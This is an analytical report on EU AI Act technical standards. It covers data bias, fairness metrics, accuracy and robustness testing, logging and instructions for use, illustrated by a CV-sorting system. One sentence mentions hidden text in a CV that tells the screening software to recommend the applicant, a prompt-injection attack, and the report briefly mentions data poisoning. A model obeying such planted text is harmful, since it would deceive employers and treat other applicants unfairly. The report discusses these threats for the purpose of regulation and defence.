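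To find out, the company would need perhaps several hundred CVs from disabled applicants. Adding them would make the test data less representative in the ordinary sense but far more useful. A standard based only on proportions would discourage collecting them. The Joint Research Centre expected the standards to tie data measures to the risks the provider has identified, and to define what evidence the provider needs for its choice of metrics. Under that approach, a company that had identified discrimination against disabled people as a risk would have a good reason to collect the extra CVs.

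### The narrow presumption in Article 42(1)

Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 42(1), a system whose training and testing data reflect that setting is presumed to comply with this requirement, even if the provider has not applied a standard.

Suppose the company trains and tests its software on CVs from applicants to Portuguese warehouses. It can use the presumption if it sells the software only to Portuguese warehouses, but it would lose the presumption if it also sold the software to Finnish hospitals.

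The presumption does not cover the rest of Article 10. The Portuguese CVs could still be full of errors, and if the warehouses have rarely hired women, data that accurately reflect the setting will also show few women being hired. The presumption also saves the company little work, because showing that the data reflect the setting is most of what Article 10(4) requires.

### From the data plan to the finished dataset

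The company starts by specifying what data it needs. Article 10(2) requires it to consider its design choices, the quantity and suitability of the available data, and its assumptions about what the data measure. The assumptions matter most for CV-sorting software, because no dataset records whether every applicant would have been good at the job. The company might instead use whether applicants were hired, but that measures what past recruiters thought of them. Whether they were still employed after a year is arguably better, but it depends partly on their manager, and it is missing for everyone the employer rejected. An assessor can verify that the company wrote down its assumption, but judging whether it is sound requires knowledge of recruitment.

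The next task is to document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. For example, a person who sent a CV to a supermarket in 2019 was applying for a job and probably did not expect the CV to be used to train software.

Davenport's outline of prEN 18284 treats raw data and annotations (the labels people add to the data) in separate clauses. This is sensible because they can have different faults. For example, every CV in a dataset may be accurate while the label "unqualified" reflects a recruiter's prejudice. For poisoning (deliberate corruption of the data), both clauses refer to the cybersecurity standard, and for bias they refer to prEN 18283.

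Article 10(2) requires the company to examine its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This easily happens with CV-sorting software. If the software rejects people with career breaks, employers do not hire them, and next year's training data contain no successful employees with career breaks. prEN 18283 also covers bias from the algorithm's design, such as giving recent experience the most weight.

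The company must then treat the biases it finds. Davenport's outline of prEN 18283 lists one clause on reducing bias in the data and another on reducing the impact of that bias. The company could, for example, give rare types of CV more weight in training or ask recruiters to relabel old CVs. It should then measure bias again, because a correction that helps one group can raise the error rate for another.

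prEN 18284 has clauses on releasing, maintaining and retiring datasets, and on the "semantic independence" of testing data. Semantic independence probably concerns cases like an applicant who sends slightly different CVs to two employers. If one version ends up in the training data and the other in the test data, the system is tested on nearly the same data it was trained on, even though the files differ. An auditor should ask how the company looked for near-duplicates, because a search for identical files would miss them.

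Providers can consult several published documents while they wait. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* describes a European technical report that adapts data quality measures from international standards. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) deals with bias throughout a system's life, and a specification from ISO/IEC (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias, starting with identifying stakeholders. But *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, points out that the data governance report and the treatment specification are not standards. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity.

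### Why "unbiased" is not one criterion

Suppose the company has done all this and wants to know whether its software is biased. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for jobs. Group A contains 500 qualified people and group B contains 300. In both groups, the software selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the others:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
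| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 | 70 |
| Total selected | 450 | 310 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

The company, the members of group B and an employer can judge the software differently and all be right about the numbers. The company can say that its software is fair because a qualified person has the same chance of being recommended in either group, and so does an unqualified one. Members of group B can reply that they get far fewer interviews. An employer may complain that a recommended candidate from group B is less likely to be qualified.

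*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act mentions unfair bias but provides no metric for it, and discusses several candidates from computer science. "Equalized odds" means equal error rates across groups, and "demographic parity" means equal selection rates. "Fairness through unawareness" means removing the protected characteristic from the data. That would not help here, because software can produce these same figures without data on anyone's group.

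Better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict either. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, *t* the share of qualified people whom the software selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects, then the qualified share of those selected is:

*tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, 89 percent of the people selected are qualified when *q* is 0.5, and 77 percent when *q* is 0.3. As long as the software selects some unqualified people, these percentages will differ between groups that have equal error rates but different values of *q*. Perfect software would select only qualified people, but it would still select 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

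The company could equalise the selection rates by selecting 450 people from group B. Since only 300 are qualified, at least 150 of those selected would be unqualified, and unqualified people in group B would be more than twice as likely to be selected as those in group A. Or the company could make its recommendations equally reliable for both groups by selecting only 30 unqualified people from group B instead of 70. Unqualified people in group B would then be less than half as likely to be selected as those in group A.

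All of this assumes that the labels are right. Suppose past recruiters underrated group B, and 100 of its 700 members labelled unqualified were qualified. If the software selected 10 of those 100, it selected 250 of the 400 qualified people in group B, or 62.5 percent, against 80 percent in group A, but the company's records would still show equal error rates.

### Who chooses the measure

Article 10 leaves the choice open, and the drafters had not settled it as of June 2025. Davenport marked the clause on measures of bias in prEN 18283 "help welcomed". In its abstract of the draft, DIN describes the scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This suggests that the provider and the deployer decide which differences count as unwanted bias, much as prEN 18228 lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable. The software in the example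 would then pass if the company specified equal error rates but fail if it specified equal selection rates.

A more basic problem with "unwanted" is that the customer may want the bias. An employer who prefers young staff may be happy with software that rejects everyone over fifty. Article 10(2) requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the customer likes them. The word "including" leaves the drafters room to cover wanted biases as well. If they don't, Annex ZA should limit what the standard claims to cover, and providers would have to deal with the remaining biases under the Act itself.

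Even without specifying one measure of bias, the standard could require providers to report selection rates, error rates and the reliability of recommendations for each relevant group. Assessors could recalculate these figures, and providers could no longer report only the one that makes their product look best.

### What EU non-discrimination law adds

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, age or ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the example, group B could point to the gap between 45 and 31 percent. The employer would answer that the software finds qualified people equally well in both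 groups. A court would then examine whether the definition of "qualified" reflects the job's actual requirements.

EU legislation sets no general percentage at which a gap becomes a particular disadvantage, and judges have disagreed about the same figures. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that required employees to have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met this condition. The Court of Justice thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted, and left the decision to the British courts. A majority of the House of Lords then found that the rule disadvantaged women, but accepted the government's justification for it.

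Many fairness tools use a "four-fifths" ratio, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The software in the example would fail, because 31 is only 69 percent of 45. The ratio gives providers a clear result, but it has no special status in EU law, and a European court would not frame the question of discrimination that way. The British rule would have passed the four-fifths test, since 68.9 is 89 percent of 77.4.

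### Tests on hiring and job-matching systems

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by changing only the name on a CV. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) added names associated with Black or white men or women to more than 500 CVs, then had language models match the CVs to 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of the tests and women's names in 11.1 percent.

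The percentages are for models from 2024 and names common in the United States, so they may not hold for current European products. The design is still useful because only the names on the CVs differ, so a difference in selection rates cannot come from qualifications. But swapping names can't detect a penalty for career breaks, which would mostly affect women whatever their names.

In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose two complementary checks for job-matching platforms. One compares how often historical data assign each skill to women and to men. The other replaces gendered expressions in interview transcripts and looks for changes in the skills that the software extracts. They give the example of a hypothetical audit in which "cleaning" goes to female-coded profiles 87 percent of the time and "electrical engineering"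 to male-coded profiles 91 percent of the time, even when both skills appear in the same interview. The paper does not report a trial of the method.

Under the proposal, serious findings block a profile or recommendation until someone corrects it, while the system only logs lesser ones. An assessor could check whether the system stopped when a fairness metric crossed its threshold, but someone still has to set that threshold. The system would also combine separate rankings made on behalf of candidates, companies and regulators. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome can depend on the voting rule.

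### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To compare groups of real applicants, a company has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Age and sex are ordinary personal data under EU data protection law. Ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are special categories, which companies may process only under strict exceptions. A company could therefore have to look for ethnic bias without being allowed to record applicants' ethnicity.

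The original AI Act permitted the processing of special categories of data to detect and correct bias in Article 10(5). The 2026 amendments put this permission in a new Article 4a, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that Article 2(7) now refers to Article 4a as an exception to the principle that the Act leaves data protection law unaffected. According to the Council of the EU, the proposal behind the amendments had aimed to let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process such data for this purpose.

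Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as strictly necessary (Article 4a(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*). The first condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for this purpose.

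Article 10(5) had five further conditions:

- technical limits on reuse, with up-to-date security and privacy protection
- strict, documented control of access
- no access for other parties
- deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- a record of why the processing was strictly necessary

An auditor can easily check access logs and deletion dates, but a ban on access by other parties could make it harder for an outside auditor to recalculate error rates by ethnic group. Deletion creates a similar problem for the company, which may need the same data again to test its next release.

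When Davenport presented the drafts, his group was not standardising this permission. He said the permission was not a requirement and the committee lacked the relevant expertise, and he asked how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary". Tests with altered names make that question harder to answer. The CV-sorting company can use invented CVs to test whether its software reacts to names, so it probably can't justify collecting applicants' ethnicity for that purpose. It has a better case for collecting ethnicity to check whether a penalty for foreign degrees falls mainly on one ethnic group, since invented CVs would not show how many real applicants in each group hold such degrees.

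## Measuring accuracy and robustness

Even with good data, a system can perform badly, so the provider must also test the finished product. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 15(4), they must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

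Machine learning engineers usually define accuracy as the share of answers that are correct. In M/613, the European Commission defines it more broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for. It warns against confusing this with the engineers' measure, "statistical accuracy", which is only one of the possible metrics.

### Where the accuracy standard went

Accuracy and robustness, the two subjects missing from Portail Qualité's July list, now have separate projects. DIN's project page *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4 of the series, prEN 18229-4, and another DIN page lists robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and neither page lists a draft.

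DIN still lists the transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", which can easily mislead providers. The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers providers to prEN 18229-2.

The two new parts will almost certainly miss CEN-CENELEC's target of the end of 2026.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, describes Part 4 as requirements and guidance on accuracy that are not specific to any sector. Before the split, the scope published by DIN included "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields or applications. Since M/613 leaves the choice of metrics and levels to providers, the standard will probably regulate only how they choose and test an error limit.

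Two supporting standards are further along. prEN 18281 covers computer vision, and CEN gives prEN ISO/IEC 23282 a nearly identical scope for software that processes language, such as a tool that reads CVs.

### Which errors count

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy is not a purely technical property. Someone has to choose the metrics, decide how to balance them, measure them on suitable data and set a threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors are tolerable.

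Their example is a system that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in images of moles. Suppose 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas. System A calls every mole healthy, while system B finds nearly all the melanomas but raises many false alarms:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Healthy moles flagged | 0 | 600 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 99.8% | 94.0% |
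| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 95% |
| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | None flagged | 3.1% |

A rule that required 95 percent statistical accuracy would pass the useless system and fail the useful one.

One remedy is to give a missed melanoma more weight than a false alarm. If a missed melanoma counts as much as 20 false alarms, A still scores better, with 400 penalty points against 620 for B. If it counts as much as 100, B scores better, with 700 against 2,000. The result changes at a weight of about 32, and data on moles cannot establish whether the right weight is above or below that. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that it is controversial to assume that anyone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

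Developers often combine recall and precision into a single F-score. A parameter sets their relative weight, but its effect is non-linear, so an outsider cannot easily tell what trade-off the developer made. Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document accuracy for particular groups of people, but does not explicitly require a separate figure for each kind of error.

A standard could solve much of this problem by requiring providers to report four counts: melanomas found, melanomas missed, healthy moles flagged and healthy moles cleared. An assessor could then calculate accuracy, recall, precision and any F-score, regardless of which one the provider advertises.

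### From a test result to a verdict

Suppose the CV-sorting company declares that its software decides correctly in at least 95 percent of cases. It tests the software on 400 CVs, and a panel of experienced recruiters agrees with 388 of the decisions, or 97 percent.

A different sample of 400 CVs would give a slightly different result, so the true rate may be lower than 97 percent. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed share of correct decisions, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

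(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here it runs from 94.8 to 98.3 percent. The software passes if the company compares its declared 95 percent with the observed result, but fails if it uses the lower end of the interval. Two other common rules give a pass:

| Rule | Figure to compare with 95% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 97.0% | Pass |
| Lower end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval | 94.8% | Fail |
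| Lower end of the two-sided 95% interval from the simpler textbook formula | 95.3% | Pass |
| One-sided 95% Wilson lower bound | 95.3% | Pass |

The one-sided bound is higher because it puts the whole 5 percent chance of error at the bottom, while the two-sided interval splits it between both ends. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree even if a standard required providers to show their accuracy "with 95% confidence", and a company could choose the formula after seeing its result.

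The rules also carry different risks of a wrong verdict. If the software's true accuracy is 94 percent, it has nearly a one in four chance of passing a 400-CV test on the observed share. With only 40 CVs, it would pass more than half the time, so companies with poor software benefit from running small tests under this rule. Under the strict Wilson rule, software with a true accuracy of 96 percent would fail a 400-CV test nearly nine times in ten, although it meets the limit. The company can reduce that risk by testing more CVs. If the software got 776 of 800 right, also 97 percent, the lower end of the interval would rise to 95.6 percent.

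Showing that a failure is rare takes a much larger test. Suppose the maker of a surgical robot claims that its AI fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. This drops below 5% at 2,995 cases, so the maker needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to support its claim with 95% confidence. If one case fails, the maker needs more than 4,700 cases in total. With no failures in 400 cases, it could only support a claim of fewer than about 1 in 130.

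The cases must also be independent. Ten photographs of one patient's skin provide less information than photographs of ten patients, because whatever causes an error in one photograph may also cause errors in the others. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that developers may get better results by splitting their data by patient rather than by image, although this makes it harder to balance the test set in other respects.

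JTC 21 has not published a draft accuracy standard that settles any of these rules. M/613 requires providers to measure accuracy "reliably", which should at least mean stating the uncertainty, but it does not specify which bound to compare with the limit.

### What the computer vision draft fixes

prEN 18281, which CEN put out for public enquiry in March 2026, shows how much a committee can settle without setting limits. It defines about forty metrics, many with a formula that anyone using the metric must follow.

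Software that detects pedestrians, for example, draws a box around each one. The box rarely matches the correct box exactly, so the draft uses "intersection over union", which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that scores 0.6 counts as a detection at the typical threshold of 0.5, but as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm at a threshold of 0.7. A provider could improve its results by lowering the threshold, without changing the software.

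The draft is inconsistent about requiring providers to state the settings that affect their results. For one tracking metric, the main text requires the provider to state the matching threshold it used. Expected calibration error, which measures how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy, depends on how many groups the provider sorts its predictions into. The draft mentions stating that number only in a note, and notes in European standards cannot contain requirements, so an assessor might be unable to fail a provider that left it out. The committee can easily correct this before publication, which CEN expects in March 2027.

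The wording on test data matters more. Under the draft, the data "should" be statistically representative of real operating conditions, which in standards is a recommendation. Where some classes are rare, however, users "shall" apply a recognised correction, such as giving each class equal weight, which is a requirement. This correction would reveal the weakness of system A in the melanoma example, which identifies all the healthy moles but none of the melanomas and so has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

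The draft organises its methods by task, such as object detection, and takes its list of tasks from prEN 18288, for which CEN ran a separate enquiry. It does not distinguish between uses, so the same metrics can apply to a shop camera and a surgical robot. It gives typical values for some metrics, but for information only, to help readers interpret a result.

This largely confirms the prediction of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that standards will support good procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. Even a single use, such as melanoma detection, may need more than one threshold. They argue that a system that replaces yearly checks by a dermatologist should perform better than dermatologists, while one that only assists a general practitioner could be acceptable with lower performance.

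But several decisions about how to test a system and judge the result depend much less on its use. A standard could require every provider to fix its metric before testing, report the counts, treat each patient or applicant as one case and compare its limit with the one-sided 95% Wilson bound. Choosing that bound is also a value judgement, because it moves some of the risk from the public to providers. The committee could make that judgement once for all providers, as legislators do when they set a stopping distance. The CV-sorting company would still choose its own limit of 95 percent, but assessors could agree on whether the software had reached it.

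### Why repeated runs differ

These calculations assume that the software always gives the same CV the same answer, but software built on a language model often doesn't. The model generates text by repeatedly selecting the next word or part of a word from several likely ones, and developers usually make that selection partly random.

Results can vary even without this randomness, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last decimal place, and the order may depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and then everything it writes afterwards. If a company rents its model from another developer, the developer may also update the model between two tests.

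Suppose the company runs the same version on the same 400 CVs five times and gets 388, 384, 391, 379 and 386 right. The average is 96.4 percent, but the worst run is below 95 percent. If the company reported only the best run, it could advertise 97.8 percent. Five runs also don't provide 2,000 independent cases, because the same difficult CVs come up each time.

The software can make the same number of mistakes each time it runs and still decide individual cases differently. If it makes 12 mistakes in each of two runs, they may affect 24 different people. An applicant rejected on Monday might have been offered an interview on Tuesday with the same CV.

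A test could therefore limit both kinds of variation. For example, a standard could require five runs with the settings the software is sold with, at least 95 percent accuracy in every run, and the same decision across all runs for at least 99 percent of CVs. The software in the example would fail both limits. Its best and worst totals differ by 12, so the decision must have changed for at least 12 of the 400 CVs, or 3 percent. Another assessor repeating the test would probably reach the same verdict, unless the software was close to a limit.

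CEN's computer vision draft requires the computation of every quantitative metric to be "fully reproducible", so two assessors with the same outputs must calculate the same score. This requirement does not oblige the system to produce the same outputs twice. Article 15(1), which requires systems to perform "consistently", is a better legal basis for limiting variation in outputs, though it sets no numerical limit.

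### Robustness of what, and to what

Testing the software on the 400 CVs also shows little about how it handles CVs that look different. A technical report on neural networks, which European standards bodies adopted from ISO and IEC, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, propose that providers first specify what must remain stable and which changes the system must withstand. The answers depend on its use, its data and the type of model. To illustrate this, they compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images:

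| | Kidney cancer study | Tuberculosis study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Tissue samples | Chest X-rays |
| Source of training images | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Source of test images | University of Aachen | The same hospital and a US collection |
| Main challenge | Six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths | A different population of patients |
| Measure | AUROC before and after the attacks, and how often attacks succeeded | AUROC on the familiar and unfamiliar images |

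AUROC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Both studies used it, but a system's success in one test would be almost no guide to its performance in the other.

The comparison shows that "robust" is meaningless without more detail. It is weaker evidence that each system needs only the kind of test it was given, because the researchers were also asking different questions. In the kidney study, the training and test images came from different places, so a change of population mattered there too. A hospital would reasonably want to know how both problems affect each system.

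*Lost in Vagueness* also defines robustness more narrowly than the Act does, focusing on whether a model's predictions stay good when its input changes. Article 15(4) covers faults in the whole system and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. For example, if the CV-sorting software cannot open an applicant's file, it should alert a recruiter instead of giving the applicant a score of zero. An assessor can test that with a damaged file, without measuring the model's accuracy.

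### Testing for changed conditions

Distribution shift means that the data a system processes in use differ from the data it was trained on. Few CVs from 2021 were written with a chatbot, so software trained on them may have learned to treat polished prose as a sign of a careful worker. To test for this, the company could keep the newest CVs, or all those from one employer, out of the training data and compare the software's accuracy on them with its usual accuracy. It would have to repeat the test on new CVs after the sale, because they were not available earlier.

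In a perturbation test, engineers change the input themselves. For text, Tamponi and colleagues distinguish changes to characters (such as typos), words (such as substitutions) and sentences (such as differences in style). The company could save each CV in another file format, add two typos or move the education section to the end. None of these changes makes a warehouse worker less qualified, so the software should reach the same decision. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks how the output responds to a meaningful change in the input. A practical advantage is that nobody has to judge whether the original decision was correct.

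Deliberate manipulation, such as hidden text that tells the software to recommend the applicant, belongs mainly to cybersecurity.

The company also needs a rule for how much performance may drop. Suppose product X's accuracy falls from 99 to 96 percent when CVs contain typos, and product Y's falls from 95 to 94. A rule allowing a drop of at most two points would pass Y and fail X, even though X makes fewer mistakes in both conditions. A minimum of 95 percent under typos would reverse the result. A standard could reasonably require both, since a large drop may indicate even worse performance under untested conditions.

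The European technical report divides methods for assessing neural networks into three categories. Statistical methods measure the drop in performance. Formal methods provide mathematical proof. An engineer may be able to prove, for example, that no change below a certain size can alter a system's decision on a particular image, but such proofs rely on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

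A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, adds a methodology for the statistical approach. It covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to CV-sorting software that uses decision trees.

### Robustness standards for each field

Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to provide shared principles and terms, and more specific ones to identify the risks in each field. For each field, experts would list the possible disturbances, their causes and suitable countermeasures. A repository run by the European standards bodies would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new methods and share experience. The repository would also include regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under national authorities' supervision.

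There is a good legal case for more detailed standards. In M/613, the European Commission accepts that standards cannot consider every intended purpose, but requires them to cover at least "a range of technical solutions and options". The Commission also allows standards for particular sectors. A standard for recruitment software could list what to test, including file formats, typos, foreign qualifications and career breaks. An assessor could then fail a company that had tested only typos.

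The proposal's call for an exhaustive list of disturbances is unrealistic. Tamponi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that nobody can identify every risk in advance. A short compulsory list for each field, with a duty to look for others, would be more practical. Even that would be a lot of work for JTC 21, which has not yet published a draft on robustness in general.

The repository also has a legal problem, because it is supposed to change quickly but the Commission assesses and cites a fixed text. M/613 requires any reference that forms part of a standard's requirements to identify clearly the specifications it covers. If a standard required providers to use whatever tests the repository currently recommended, the Commission would be approving tests that did not yet exist. The repository could still be useful as guidance if its managers watched for companies recommending tests that their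 own products pass easily.

### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, working with organisations such as metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for reliable measurement. The Act does not require the Commission to produce any benchmarks, sets no deadline and gives no presumption of conformity to a system that scores well on one.

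There is little sign of progress on these benchmarks. In 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether they were being developed and what form they would take. The Commission's clearest step on measurement so far is M/613, which leaves the work to JTC 21. Academics have offered some help, for instance in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which compares the Act's terms with those of machine learning research to inform both the standards and the benchmarks.

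Researchers already use shared benchmarks to compare models under the same conditions. RobustBench tests resistance to deliberate attacks, and WILDS tests performance under distribution shift. A similar benchmark for recruitment would make providers' results comparable. Each provider now chooses its own test CVs, so a system that scores 97 percent on one provider's set may be worse than a system that scores 94 percent on another's.

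If the CVs were public, however, developers could train their software on them, and the scores would soon mean little. A metrology institute could keep the CVs secret and run the tests itself. It would need either permission to use real people's CVs or a way to write realistic ones, and it would need recruiters to agree on who is qualified. It would also have to replace the CVs regularly, because jobs and the way people write about them change.

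## Logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity

Testing before sale cannot catch every mistake, so the AI Act also requires providers to prepare for mistakes in use. The system must keep logs, come with instructions that explain it, allow people to intervene, and withstand attacks. Logging is the easiest of these requirements for an assessor to check, and cybersecurity is the hardest.

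### What the system must log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German association of electrical engineers, lists three purposes for these logs: revealing risks and significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after the sale, and helping deployers monitor their own use of it.

Two draft standards, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970, supply the detail. CEN sent the first to DIN and the other national bodies for enquiry in May 2026 and is adopting the second, whose development ISO and IEC lead. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard provides the technical foundations and the European one connects them to the Act. prEN 18229-1 cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so at least part of the international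 text, including any weak clauses in that part, becomes a requirement of the European standard.

prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. For example, if the maker of CV-sorting software schedules a monthly comparison of rejection rates by age and the June comparison never runs, the software could log that as an event.

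The draft also explains that an authority or the provider should be able to use the logs to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An assessor can test whether the logs allow this.

According to the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the recorded data and a severity level. The Joint Research Centre suggested that standards could also define a minimum set of information for every system, including software versions and user decisions. A log entry for one application might look like this:

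| Field | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-14T09:26:41+01:00 | Compare with the employer's email records |
| Source | Ranking component, server 2 | Find the component in the technical documentation |
| Event | Recommendation issued | Find the event on the provider's list of events to log |
| Software version | 3.2 | Compare with the version in the conformity assessment |
| Input | CV 48213 and its digital fingerprint | Recalculate the fingerprint from the stored CV |
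| Output | Score 41, "do not interview" | Run version 3.2 on the same CV |
| User action | Recruiter 17 chose "interview" at 10:02 | Compare with the invitation sent |
| Severity | Routine | Compare with the provider's definitions |

To test for completeness, an assessor could take 100 CVs that an employer received in March and look for each one in the log. Two assessors should identify the same CVs as having no entry or an entry without a version number. ISO/IEC 24970 also requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. The assessor can fill the log memory of a test system and check whether it behaves as documented.

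The 2025 draft's clause on traceability only recommends timestamps, the most basic field in a log, saying that entries "should be timestamped". According to VDE, another clause requires logs to capture timestamps, so the committee may only need to make the two clauses consistent. The European standard could remove the doubt by requiring timestamps.

### How long to keep logs, and of what

Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, prEN 18229-1 requires the provider to keep them longer, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. An older job applicant might suspect discrimination only a year later, after a trade union has compared dozens of rejections, and logs kept for only six months would be gone by then.

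The assessor can easily verify that the company keeps its logs for two years. Deciding whether a lost interview is irreversible is harder, because the company could say that the applicant can apply elsewhere, and the applicant could answer that this particular job is gone. A standard could avoid this dispute by setting a minimum retention period for recruitment logs, for example one based on the deadlines for bringing a discrimination claim.

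Longer retention also reduces applicants' privacy, because logs about them are personal data. The company could store only a fingerprint of each CV, a short code calculated from the file. But once it deleted the CV, nobody could rerun the software on it to check the score. ISO/IEC 24970 requires providers to explain and justify such privacy constraints, but does not specify how to balance them.

The provider also has to decide which events to log. prEN 18229-1 groups them by purpose, with separate requirements for events that could signal hazardous situations or substantial modifications, and for events the provider or deployer needs for monitoring. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 states that developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

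An assessor can compare the log with the provider's list of events, but needs some knowledge of recruitment to notice what is missing from the list. If the software logged every score but not which CVs recruiters opened, the log would look complete, but the assessor could not tell from it whether anyone had read a CV ranked below the top twenty.

The Act gives providers less discretion over what to log for remote biometric identification. The logs must record the times of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An assessor can check these items one by one.

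### Instructions for use

Since JTC 21 split the old joint draft, prEN 18229-2 has covered transparency and prEN 18229-3 has covered human oversight. However, a March entry from the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), put both subjects in Part 3.

Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) quotes an ISO/IEC report that uses another common meaning of transparency, the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A company that published all its code and training data would be very transparent in that sense, but a recruiter using its system might still not know what a score of 41 meant.

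The provider explains the system mainly through the instructions for use. These must include:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, including its intended purpose and accuracy
- any changes the provider planned in advance
- the human oversight measures
- the hardware the system needs, and its maintenance
- how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs

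An assessor can go through this list and mark what is missing. They can also check whether some items are correct, for example by comparing the accuracy figure in the instructions with the one in the test report.

But instructions can contain every item and still mislead. Suppose they correctly state that the software has "a recall of 0.95 for qualified applicants". This means it recommends 95 of every 100 qualified people, but a recruiter could easily think it means that 95 of every 100 recommended people are qualified. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified and the software also recommends 90 of the other 900, then only 95 of the 185 people it recommends are qualified, or about 51 percent.

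Article 13 requires information that is "comprehensible to deployers", so the assessor has a legal basis for asking whether recruiters understand the instructions. The provider could test this by giving them to 30 recruiters who have never used the software. It could then ask the recruiters what a score of 41 means, which jobs they should not use the software for, and what they should do if it rejects every applicant over fifty. The provider would have to write down the correct answers and the pass mark beforehand.

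Medical device makers already do something similar. The international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, requires them to evaluate with users whether people can operate a device safely, including with the help of its instructions. A test with recruiters would cost far less than one with surgeons, but it would not show that the software's eventual users will have read the instructions.

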